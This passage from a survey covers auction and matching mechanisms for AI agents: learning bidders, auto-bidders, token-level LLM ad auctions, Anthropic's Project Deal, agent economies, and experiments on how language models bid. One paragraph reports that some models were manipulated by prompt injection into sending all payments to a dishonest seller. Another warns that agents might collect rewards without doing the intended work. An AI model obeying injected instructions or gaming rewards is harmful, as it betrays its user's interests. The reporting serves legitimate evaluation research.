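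Now suppose the item is worth only 0.4 to A. If A reports this honestly, its agent loses to B's and A gains nothing. If A reports 1, its agent wins every time at an average price of 0.27, so A gains about 0.13 per auction. The items then go to the user who values them less. A second-price auction is still strategy-proof for anyone who bids in it directly, but nothing leads B's agent to learn to bid B's full value.

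A larger exaggeration reduces the price further. The higher the value A reports, the less often A's agent bids below 0.5 in the early rounds, so B's agent has fewer wins to learn from and keeps its bids more evenly spread. The average price then approaches half of B's report. The game between the users has many equilibria, in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other may report almost any value within a range, so the seller can't predict its revenue. Other researchers had found that agents learn to bid honestly if they all start with a long period of random bids.

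The outcome is different in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. A's agent now saves money by bidding less, but whenever it bids below 0.5, B's agent can win at a profit and learns to bid more. The bids settle near 0.5, so the user with the higher value wins and pays roughly the second-highest value. For the users, this is like a second-price auction with honest bidders, so neither gains by misreporting their value to their agent.

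Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two agents that rarely choose bids with clearly worse past results than others, provided the overall pattern of bids stabilizes. Low regret alone doesn't guarantee it. Suppose two users both value an item at 1, and their agents always place matching bids, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each agent wins half the time and earns about 0.27 on average. No constant bid would have earned either agent more, so neither has any regret, but the seller receives only 0.46 on average.

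Honest reporting is also not the best strategy when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots at once. In one example, the upper slot gets twice as many clicks as the lower one, and both users value a click at 1. If both report this honestly, the seller gets 31% of the total value. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value allowed and the other about 0.54, and the seller's share falls to 11%. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that closely matches simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan have not fully proved it.

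### Advertisers and their bidding software

Many online advertisers already delegate their bidding. An advertiser gives software called an auto-bidder either a budget or a limit on the average cost per sale. The auto-bidder then bids on individual searches to get as much value as it can within that limit. Unlike the users above, the advertiser in this model doesn't care about money left over.

One would expect an advertiser with a smaller budget to win less. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, give an example in which it can win more. Two advertisers compete for four searches in second-price auctions:

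| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to B | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Advertiser A has a budget of 20 and advertiser B has 49. In this example, each auto-bidder bids the same percentage of its advertiser's value on every search, and never more than 100%. If A and B report their budgets honestly, the auto-bidders may settle on 70% for A and 91% for B. A then wins searches 1 and 2 for a total of about 19, and B wins searches 3 and 4 for a total of 35. Neither can afford to raise its percentage enough to win another search.

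If A instead reports a budget of 10, the auto-bidders settle on 100% for A and about 22% for B. A wins three searches worth 72.1 in total, up from 42.1, and pays 10 for them. B can't win back search 3 because, with A's bids, searches 3 and 4 would together cost 50, which is 1 more than B has. This outcome was also possible when A reported its budget honestly, but the lower report rules out the outcome that is worse for A.

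Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that neither second-price nor first-price auctions guarantee that honest reporting is best for the advertiser in every equilibrium the auto-bidders might reach. This is true whether advertisers report budgets or cost limits. The guarantee also fails for any other auction that is strategy-proof for ordinary bidders, treats all bidders alike, and gives the same result when every bid is multiplied by the same number.

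The analysis of first-price auctions treats each search as a tiny part of a continuous supply. With two advertisers, A wins a search when the ratio of its value to B's is above a threshold set by their budgets. For some patterns of values, A can lower the threshold and win more searches by reporting a smaller budget. This doesn't happen when both advertisers value much the same searches, and they then do best by reporting honestly. Advertisers therefore have less reason to misreport when competition is strong for every search.

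This result is consistent with Kolumbus and Nisan's first-price result, which concerns users who want the most profit from one kind of item. Advertisers who want the most value from a varied set of searches have more ways to gain from a false report. Alimohammadi and colleagues find that first-price auctions make honest reporting the best strategy if auto-bidders must bid the same percentage on every search. But bidding the same percentage isn't the best way to bid in a first-price auction, so an advertiser might get around the restriction by splitting its campaign into several with different limits.

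*Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) uses a weaker standard than honesty in every equilibrium. It compares the worst outcome an advertiser could get by being honest with the worst it could get by lying, and does the same for the best outcomes. Under second-price rules, honesty does at least as well as lying in both comparisons for two advertisers with cost limits whose auto-bidders use a single percentage. The budget example above would fail the comparison of worst outcomes, since A's worst result is 42.1 with an honest report and 72.1 with the false one.

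### Auctions over generated text

An ordinary advertising auction determines whose finished advertisement appears. A language model can write one text that promotes several advertisers, such as an airline and a resort in Hawaii. The auction then has to determine how much influence each advertiser has over the wording.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction held token by token. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid. At each step, every model gives its probabilities for the next token. The auction mixes these probabilities according to the bids, draws a token from the mixture, and repeats until the text is complete.

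Advertisers would struggle to put a money value on every possible text, so the design assumes very little about their preferences. An advertiser's ideal is the set of probabilities its own model gives. It prefers one set to another if every probability in the first is at least as close to the ideal as the matching probability in the second, and on the same side of it. For example, an advertiser whose ideal is 60% for one word and 40% for another prefers 70/30 to 80/20. It could prefer either 80/20 or 50/50, because those fall on opposite sides of its ideal.

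The auction should also be monotone, meaning that a higher bid never gives an advertiser a worse mixture. Averaging the probabilities, weighted by the bids, has this property. Averaging their logarithms instead is closer to how developers combine goals in RLHF, but it isn't monotone. Suppose one advertiser's model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another's gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. With equal bids, averaging the logarithms raises the first word to about 56%, although both advertisers want 50%. An advertiser that raises its bid from zero to match the other's therefore moves that word away from the 50% it wants.

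Dütting and colleagues show that any auction meeting two conditions is equivalent to one with a monotone rule, so a designer who wants both conditions needs to consider only monotone rules. The first condition is that an advertiser pays more if and only if it gets a better mixture. The second is that, for any two bids an advertiser could make, which one gets it the better mixture doesn't depend on what the other advertisers bid.

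Monotonicity also lets the auction charge a version of the second price. Suppose the next word is "flight" or "hotel". The airline's model would choose "flight" 90% of the time, and the resort's would choose "hotel" 90% of the time. Both bid 1, so the weighted average gives each word a 50% chance. The auction draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "hotel" if the number is below that word's probability.

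An advertiser pays only when its bid changes the text in its favour. If the number is 0.6, the word is "flight", but it would have been "hotel" if the airline had bid less than 0.6. The airline therefore pays 0.6, even if it bid more. If the number is 0.4, the word is "hotel" and the airline pays nothing. It also pays nothing if the number is 0.95, because the word would have been "flight" even without its bid. On average, the airline pays about 0.15 for this word.

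Dütting and colleagues tried both mixing rules on a modified version of Google's Bard, prompted to write for different advertisers. With the weighted average, the text mentioned both the airline and the resort when the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. With the logarithmic rule, it mentioned both only at 45% and 50%. The weighted average did worse when the advertisers were direct competitors. When Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort had nearly equal bids, the text advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which existed.

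The design assumes that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's true model. But because it uses a weighted average, an advertiser can gain by exaggerating, just as raters could. Suppose the airline supplies a model that always chooses "flight". With a bid of 1, the chance of "flight" rises from 50% to 55%, and the airline's average payment rises to about 0.17. With its honest model, the airline would have to bid about 1.29 to get the same chance, and would pay 0.21. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that advertisers could manipulate their models usefully, because language models are so opaque. But an advertiser could exaggerate without understanding how its model works, since the models in the demonstration differed only in their prompts and the advertiser could write a pushier one.

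### What a weaker agent costs its user

In all these auctions, every bidder has equally good software. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have better agents than others. In December 2025 the company set up a second-hand market for 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents based on Claude then posted offers, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking their users for approval.

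The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals from one of the Opus runs were carried out. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their users later exchanged the goods in person.

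In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In an extreme case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so some of the price difference may reflect better choices of trading partner.

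The people who lost out this way hardly seemed to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. The survey also showed them the goods they would have gained and lost in each run. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This split could easily be due to chance, but the group was too small to rule out a real preference. If people can't tell that their agent is weak, they have no reason to replace it, and competition between providers won't remove the gap.

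Users' instructions to their agents mattered less than which model they had. Sellers who asked for tough bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who asked for tough bargaining didn't pay less. The agents followed stylistic instructions closely, and one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. They were less reliable at meeting users' needs, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

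The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic had done little to make the market competitive. It also sells the stronger model, which did better. Still, because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the results are better evidence than a comparison of people who had chosen their own agents would be.

### Taking away the advantage of speed

Agents can differ in speed as well as skill. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain faster and faster because each user wants the best deal. Stock traders have already been in such a race, and economists have designed rules to end it.

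Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at 100, and public news then raises its value to 101. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while ten fast traders try to accept it. If all eleven are equally fast, the dealer loses the race ten times out of eleven. The winning trader gains 1 without discovering anything, since everyone saw the same news. Dealers cover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which raises costs for ordinary investors.

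In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out the trades at a single price that balances supply and demand. The dealer usually has time to withdraw. If it fails to, the ten traders have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards 101. A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the dealer benefits only if the news arrives right at the end of an interval, which happens about one time in a thousand.

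The usual objection to batch auctions is that they slow down price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information. Prices in a continuous market can change as soon as news arrives, but a batch market shows no new price until the interval ends, so traders elsewhere who rely on that price have to wait too. With intervals of a tenth of a second, the delay is too short to matter to most people who use share prices, but the harm grows as intervals get longer.

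Language-model agents may take several seconds to read an offer and reply, so a batch market would need much longer intervals to put a slow agent on equal terms with a fast one. Longer intervals would do little harm in a market for used bicycles, whose value doesn't change by the minute, but a lot of harm in a market for shares. Collecting offers before showing them to buyers could also help, since buyers' agents in Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market for AI agents, tended to accept the first offer they received.

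### Markets designed for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose more extensive rules. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade, and "permeability" to mean how easily events inside it affect the human economy. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in American share prices. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to ordinary businesses.

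One proposal is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. This would partly separate the agents' economy from the human one, and could also settle conflicts between users. Suppose two assistants are trying to book the same holiday flat for their users. One could give way in return for credits from the other, then spend them later on something its user cares about more.

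To make such a market fair, Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user starts with the same number of credits, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing time or data. The result should pass the *envy test*, meaning that no user would prefer another's resources and leftover credits to their own.

For example, suppose two users start with 100 credits each. The first values a computing slot at 90 credits and a dataset at 30, while the second values them at 50 and 70. The first gets the slot for 60 credits, and the second gets the dataset for 40. The first now has the slot and 40 credits, worth 130 in total to them. If they swapped, the first would have the dataset and 60 credits, worth only 90 to them. The second's total would also fall from 130 to 90, so neither envies the other.

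Equal credits don't make agents equally capable, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable ones may bid better. The Anthropic experiment suggests this is a serious problem, because all 69 people had $100, but those with the weaker model still got worse deals. A strategy-proof auction would help more than free bargaining, since an agent's best bid is then what the item is worth to its user. But the market would need agents that actually bid this value, because learning agents can undo the guarantee, as they did in the repeated second-price auctions. Agents would also need to work out what their users want, and an auction can't correct a mistake about that.

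Exchanging credits for money also creates a conflict. If people can freely buy credits, the rich soon have more of them, and starting everyone with equal credits makes little difference. If they can't, the owners of computers and data may have no reason to accept credits as payment. Tomašev and colleagues say that a completely sealed market would be useless and suggest that humans oversee the exchange, but don't say how much to allow.

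Giving each person the same credits also requires a way to stop people from claiming them twice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, which could come from an iris scan or from already verified people vouching for the newcomer. Sellers' agents could also carry digitally signed records of completed deals. A buyer's agent could verify the signature, but should rely on the record only if it trusts the issuer. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would still be left out of the auction, and Tomašev and colleagues say these people would need some other arrangement.

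The same currency could be used to pay agents for work on public goals such as reducing pollution, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "mission economy". They warn that agents might collect the reward without doing the intended work, and that progress towards one goal may harm another. They don't test any of these designs. They also note that no single company or government controls how permeable the agent economy becomes, so even a well-designed barrier would work only if many of them agreed to keep it.

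## Do people and language models respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

A strategy-proof auction works as intended only if bidders bid what the item is worth to them. Economists have tested for decades whether people do this, and have recently begun testing language models.

### People who misreport when honesty is best

Deferred acceptance, which matches students to schools or doctors to hospitals, is a good test of whether people respond to incentives as the theory assumes, because the stakes are high. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara apply to three schools with one place each. Ann and Ben both like school X best, and Ben's second choice is school Y, which is Cara's first. X ranks Ann above Ben, and Y ranks Ben above Cara. Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest. X rejects Ben, who then applies to Y. Y provisionally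 accepts him and rejects Cara, who applies to her next choice.

Ben lost nothing by asking for X first, because Y had accepted Cara only provisionally. Whatever the preferences, no student does worse by ranking schools truthfully, so the procedure is strategy-proof for students. Under the older Boston mechanism, once used by that city's schools, Y's acceptance of Cara would have been final. Ben would have missed both schools, and would have done better to put Y first.

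Many people misreport their preferences even when honesty can't hurt them, as if they were under the Boston mechanism, which can penalise honest rankings. The economists Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel, who could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. The money came with no conditions and the programmes didn't see the rankings, yet applicants often ranked a programme without the scholarship above the same programme with it. Researchers usually can't tell a false ranking from an unusual taste, but very few people would really prefer to go without the money. Some applicants may have thought that asking for it would reduce their chances, as it might in an ordinary application. Weaker applicants were more likely to make this mistake.

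*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites similar evidence from the American system that assigns new doctors to hospitals. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* reviews earlier work and reports that typically between 30% and 70% of people in laboratory experiments rank honestly under deferred acceptance.

People also misplay the second-price auction. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2017 experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, in which about half of participants' bids matched their values and about 40% were higher. Overbidding is an understandable mistake, since a higher bid wins more often and the winner pays only the second-highest bid. But the extra wins come only when that price is more than the item is worth to the bidder.

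### Making the safe choice easy to see

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily and bidders drop out when they choose. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the second-last dropped out. If everyone stays until the price reaches their value, the result is the same as in a sealed second-price auction with honest bids. Vickrey used this equivalence to argue that honesty is best in the sealed auction. But *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which people randomly assigned to the ascending auction played roughly as theory predicts, while those assigned to the sealed auction did not.

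Li's explanation is that the ascending auction is *obviously* strategy-proof, meaning that whenever a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing with it.

Suppose a team values an hour of computing at 10 and the clock price has reached 7. If the team leaves now, it gets nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at 10, the worst outcome is also getting nothing. Once the price passes 10, leaving still gets the team nothing, but if it stays and wins, it pays more than the hour is worth to it. The team can therefore decide when to leave without thinking about the other bidders.

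In the sealed auction, the worst result of bidding 10 is also nothing, but the best result of bidding 12 is a gain of 10, when nobody else bids. Bidding 12 never beats bidding 10 against the *same* rival bids, but the team can discover this only by checking the possible rival bids case by case. The sealed auction is therefore strategy-proof but not "obviously strategy-proof".

Bidders in a clock auction also don't have to understand the pricing formula, because according to *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022), staying in until the price exceeds one's value is obviously best however the auctioneer chooses the prices.

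Shah and colleagues used published summaries of earlier experiments to estimate the size of these effects on people. The average error was 9.3% of the average honest bid in the sealed auction, 5.8% in a clock auction that hid when rivals dropped out, and 3.5% in one that showed it.

Obviousness seems to be only part of the reason. In an experiment in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising clock determine the outcome. They faced the same choice as in the ordinary sealed auction, so Li's theory predicts no improvement. The clock display still removed about half the difference in errors between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. The paper's explanation is that the clock leads people to compare a bid with the one just above it, whereas entering a single number doesn't prompt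 any comparison.

Designers can't always have an obviously strategy-proof rule. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version for arbitrary school priorities. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) reports that when bidders want several items and value a bundle at the sum of its parts, no obviously strategy-proof rule always achieves the greatest total value. VCG does achieve it, so it remains useful even though participants may have trouble seeing why they should be honest.

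### Older models in auctions

Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison on four language models. Each auction had three bidders with whole-dollar values from $0 to $49. In the clock auction, bidders couldn't see when rivals left. The researchers chose models that still made enough errors to study.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed auction | Average bid minus value, clock auction |
|---|---|---|
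| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock helped all four models, as it helps people, but in the sealed auction the models mostly bid too little, whereas people bid too much. Bids also varied widely around the averages. Claude's typical bid was about $2 above or below its value, and these errors partly cancelled out in its average.

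The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the plans suggest where the errors came from. Most often, a model planned to bid a little below its value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but the models also did this in an auction where the winner doesn't. GPT-4o hardly responded to the payment rule. It bid 82% of its value on average in first-price auctions and 88% in both second-price and third-price auctions. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids are two thirds of the value, the full value and twice the value, respectively.

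GPT-4o did respond to other rules. In a simulated version of eBay run by Shah and colleagues, GPT-4o bidders placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period when the auction closed at a fixed time, but only 7% when a late bid extended the auction. Human bidders also bid late more often on eBay, where auctions closed at a fixed time, than in the early Amazon auctions, where late bids extended them.

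Changes in wording also moved the bids. Zhu and colleagues measured the average size of the error, ignoring its direction:

| Text added to the sealed auction | Average error without it | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| The possible results of winning and losing, laid out in words | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| An instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
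| A question about what the others will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| An instruction to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Prompts that stated facts about the rules improved the models' bidding, while a prompt asking them to think about their opponents made it worse. That prompt drew attention to others' bids, which don't affect the best bid. The evidence for individual prompts is fairly weak. The worst-case instruction had no clear effect in any test, and the other effects are not statistically significant when each of the four models counts as one observation.

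The plans were a poor guide to whether a change had improved the bids, and a developer who judged the prompts by them would have picked the wrong one. The worst-case instruction raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2% to 43% but did not clearly change the bids. The statement about winning and paying improved the bids, although none of the 600 plans written after it repeated it.

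In deferred acceptance with four students and four schools, the same models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only sends a student to their next choice reduced this to 0.2%. Zhu and colleagues also tested an obviously strategy-proof version, which exists only for certain school priorities. In this version, a student answers questions such as whether school X is their favourite of those left. Gemini and GPT-4o made no mistakes, but Claude got 8.2% of these decisions wrong, even though its true ranking was in the prompt.

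### How much newer models have improved

Errors like these have largely disappeared in newer models, at least in simple auctions. Shah and colleagues compared the same GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models with GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, and with Llama-3-8B, a small older model. In auctions where each bidder knows how much it values the item, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory prescribes, while Llama's errors were several times larger than people's.

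Newer models also explain the auction better. A model acting as judge found that 45% of plans from a newer group, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, stated why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of plans from the older group. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the interface matters less once a model bids close to its value, although the model can still misread a badly worded description.

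Progress is less clear when bidders don't know what the item is worth. Suppose several firms bid for the same oil field, each with its own estimate of how much oil is there. The winner is usually a firm whose estimate was too high, so it tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse, and a sensible bidder allows for it when bidding. Among people, the winner's curse is worse when the winner pays its own bid than when it pays the second-highest bid. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in all five models, including GPT-5-mini.

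These comparisons also show the limits of using language models as stand-ins for people. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do, so a designer might use them to guess which of two formats people will find harder, but not to predict the size or direction of people's errors. GPT-5-mini makes too few errors to be of much use for comparing formats.

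### Newer models in matching markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier to find lies that improve an agent's match. The researchers ran each combination of procedure, model, set of preferences and cover story 100 times. They used the instructions from an earlier experiment on people where possible.

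| Procedure | How it works | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest reports by people | Honest reports by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Places hold applicants provisionally | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Drops claims that push out others without getting the claimant the place, then runs again | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in a random order | Yes | 40% to 60% | 99% to 100% |
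| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade their priorities | Yes | 56% to 96% | Mostly 70% to 90% for Gemini |

The first two rows compare people and models under the same instructions and similar preferences. The human figures in the other two rows come from separate experiments, so those comparisons are rougher.

People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted procedure than under ordinary deferred acceptance, although only the ordinary one is strategy-proof. The models were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance, as the theory predicts. But Gemini was less honest under top trading cycles, where lying can't help, than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where it sometimes can. The paper suggests that top trading cycles may be too complicated for a model to follow reliably.

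The procedures mostly produced what their designers intended. A match is stable if no applicant and place would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of runs in every setting, while free negotiation with partners assigned at random each round did so in at most 60%. When applicants could choose whom to talk to, results ranged from poor to nearly perfect. The paper calls a match efficient if no other match would make one applicant better off without making another worse off. Random serial dictatorship produced an efficient match in at least 99% of runs, and random negotiation in at most 46%. Top trading cycles should always produce one, but did so in less than half of runs in some settings because agents misreported their preferences.

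The models often misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, which is simple to manipulate, and they usually gained by it. They also misreported under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where manipulation is more complicated, but many of those misreports harmed the model that made them.

The models may have reported honestly partly because they remembered the procedures from their training data. They mentioned the procedures' names and best strategies, although the prompts contained neither. Deferred acceptance is standard textbook material, and a model may do worse under a rule that nobody has written about. The average rate of honest reporting was also about 4 percentage points lower when the prompt described an otherwise identical problem as a job market rather than as schools or nurseries.

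The experiments also gave each agent its preferences as a finished list, whereas the agents in Anthropic's second-hand market had to work them out from a short interview.

### Markets where no strategy is always best

Most trade doesn't go through a procedure with a known best strategy. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for customers search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. The researchers examined how well off the customers ended up, whether their agents favoured some offers for irrelevant reasons, and which tricks worked on those agents.

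The best models came close to the ideal result when the search showed them the right businesses, but did much worse when they had more options. Every model favored the first offer so strongly that replying quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as making a better offer.

Agents that take the first acceptable offer undermine the usual argument for competition. Suppose a customer would pay up to 70 for a repair, and three businesses could each do it for 40. If the customer's agent compares all the offers, a business that asks for 60 loses to one that asks for 55, and the price falls towards 40. If the agent takes the first acceptable offer, the fastest business can ask for 70. The others gain nothing by cutting their prices, so they spend money on speed.

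Models differed in how well they resisted manipulation, which ranged from fake credentials and psychological pressure to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was manipulated only by the strongest injected instructions. GPT-4o and some small open models sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but a market will usually contain both strong and weak models.

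Researchers writing in Harvard Business Review in 2026 simulated trade between companies whose AI agents look for business partners. They varied how much commercially relevant information the companies disclosed, how much authority the agents had, whether reputations were visible, and how rigidly a protocol structured the conversation. Only disclosure helped consistently. Reputation helped mainly by attracting attention, and authority helped when agents moved from assessing a deal to committing to it. The structured protocol made agents less likely to get through the early and middle stages of a deal.

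A formal procedure may have done better than free conversation in the matching experiment because it replaced the conversation with a calculation, and the agents already knew everyone's preferences. The companies' agents, by contrast, still had to find out what the other side could offer, and a rigid protocol may have prevented them from asking. The simulation also measured whether deals progressed, so a protocol that stopped bad deals would score poorly. The published account names no models and gives no effect sizes, so it supports little more than testing protocols before imposing them.

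### Do models have preferences for a mechanism to work on?

A bidder can make a mistake only if it has a goal. In these experiments the researchers supplied the goal, such as maximising profit. Mechanisms like those of Bergemann and colleagues, which are meant to govern a model through its own aims, require the model to have reasonably consistent aims.

Suppose an agent prefers a computing slot to a dataset, a dataset to extra storage, and extra storage to a computing slot. No set of values fits these preferences, so the agent has no true values to report. It would also pay a small fee for each swap to an item it prefers, and after three swaps it would have its original item back and have paid three fees.

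In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested models for this kind of inconsistency by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and a single scale of values predicted their choices better. Bergemann and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the choices of AI systems can be coherent and stable. But the models were answering hypothetical questions in a fixed format, and a model that answers consistently in that format can answer differently when the same choices appear in another context.

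Bergemann and colleagues suggest applying the theory to each prompt separately, which deals with part of this problem. If a user tells an agent to be frugal, its choices ought to change, and a designer can treat a frugal agent and an extravagant one as two types.

But prompts can also make models play worse. When Zhu and colleagues told models to be averse to risk, the models bid further below their values. Honesty is best in a second-price auction for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever they think about risk, so the instruction can't have given the models a preference that made the lower bids correct. The same is true of the job-market story, since honesty was best under deferred acceptance whatever the agents wanted.

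The revelation principle is also affected, because its proof replaces one set of rules with another and assumes that participants have the same preferences under both. If part of an agent's prompt comes from the mechanism or from a seller's message, changing the rules can change the agent's preferences. The designer can then no longer assume that a simple form asking for honest reports will work as well as the procedure it replaces. In practice the format matters for people too, since they bid differently in the sealed auction and the clock auction.

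### What a designer can safely assume

Economists sometimes predict participants' mistakes and plan for them. For example, a seller who knows that people overbid in second-price auctions can plan for the extra revenue. This approach works badly for language models. Their errors differ in direction from people's, vary between models and may vanish in the next version, and a prediction based on GPT-4o would already be wrong for GPT-5-mini.

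A designer could instead make different assumptions for different purposes. A designer looking for loopholes is safer assuming that agents will find any lie that benefits them, as they did under the Boston mechanism. A rule that people don't exploit because they don't see how may soon be exploited by agents that do. When the designer is working out what happens if everyone behaves as intended, it is safer to assume that some agents will choose wrongly even if the best choice is obvious.

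Because of the second assumption, it matters how much a bidder loses by making a mistake. Suppose three bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 50 and two of them bid honestly in a second-price auction. The third values the item at 30 and gains 3.60 on average if it bids 30. If it bids 26.70, an error about as large as GPT-4o's average, the mistake matters only when the highest rival bid lies between 26.70 and 30, so its average gain falls only to 3.48. A small error therefore does little harm, but a bid of 15 would halve the gain.

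Mistakes do much more harm in some other mechanisms. In the menu for a biased monitor described earlier, an honest misjudgement of 0.1 wiped out nearly all the benefit of using the stronger agent. Honesty is the best choice in both the auction and the menu, so an analysis that assumes perfect play doesn't reveal this difference. A designer who expects mistakes has good reason to prefer a rule like the auction's, even if it could achieve somewhat less under perfect play.

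Designers should test how a mechanism is presented to agents as well as its rule. A clock format or a sentence explaining why honesty is safe is easy to add, but its effect depends on the model, and the user's instructions may counteract it. Designers should test the actual wording, score what the agents do rather than how they explain it, and repeat the test when the models change.

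## What can participants and operators do outside the rules?

A designer who has tested the rules, the wording and the models must also consider moves that the rules don't mention. A bidder can register under two names, or agree on the result with a rival beforehand. A written report can contain instructions to the language model that reads it, and the operator can announce one set of rules and apply another. The proofs in earlier sections mostly assume that none of this happens.

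### One bidder under several names

Suppose the institute again sells two computing slots by VCG, which charges each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders. C values the pair at 12 and a single slot at nothing. The only other bidder, D, values the pair at 11. If both bid their true values, C wins and pays 11.

D can instead register as two bidders, D1 and D2, who each offer 12 for one slot. Their combined offer of 24 beats C's 12. Without D1, the most the other bidders could get is 12, whether C takes the pair or D2 takes a slot. With D1, the other bidders still get 12, all from D2's slot. D1 therefore pays 12 − 12 = 0. The same calculation gives D2 a price of zero, so D gets both slots for free.

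If each name offers an amount x between 6 and 12, each pays 12 − x. With offers of 7, D pays 10 in total, and with higher offers it pays less. Even a bidder who valued the pair at 1 could win it instead of C this way.

Makoto Yokoo and two co-authors proved in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2004) that no auction for combinations of items can always achieve the greatest total value and also make false names unprofitable. The example suggests why. Suppose two real people each value one slot at 12 and compete with C. An efficient auction has to give them the slots, and each would still have won with any offer above zero. A strategy-proof auction therefore can't charge either of them anything, or they would gain by offering less. The institute can't distinguish these two people from D1 and D2, so D also pays nothing.

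False names are profitable here because C wants both slots or neither. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that they can't be profitable under VCG if the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular, meaning that an extra item adds less value the more items they already have. If C valued one slot at 7 and the pair at 12, D would pay at least 7 under each of its two names, because C could have used that slot. D would then pay at least 14 in total for slots it could win under its own name for 12.

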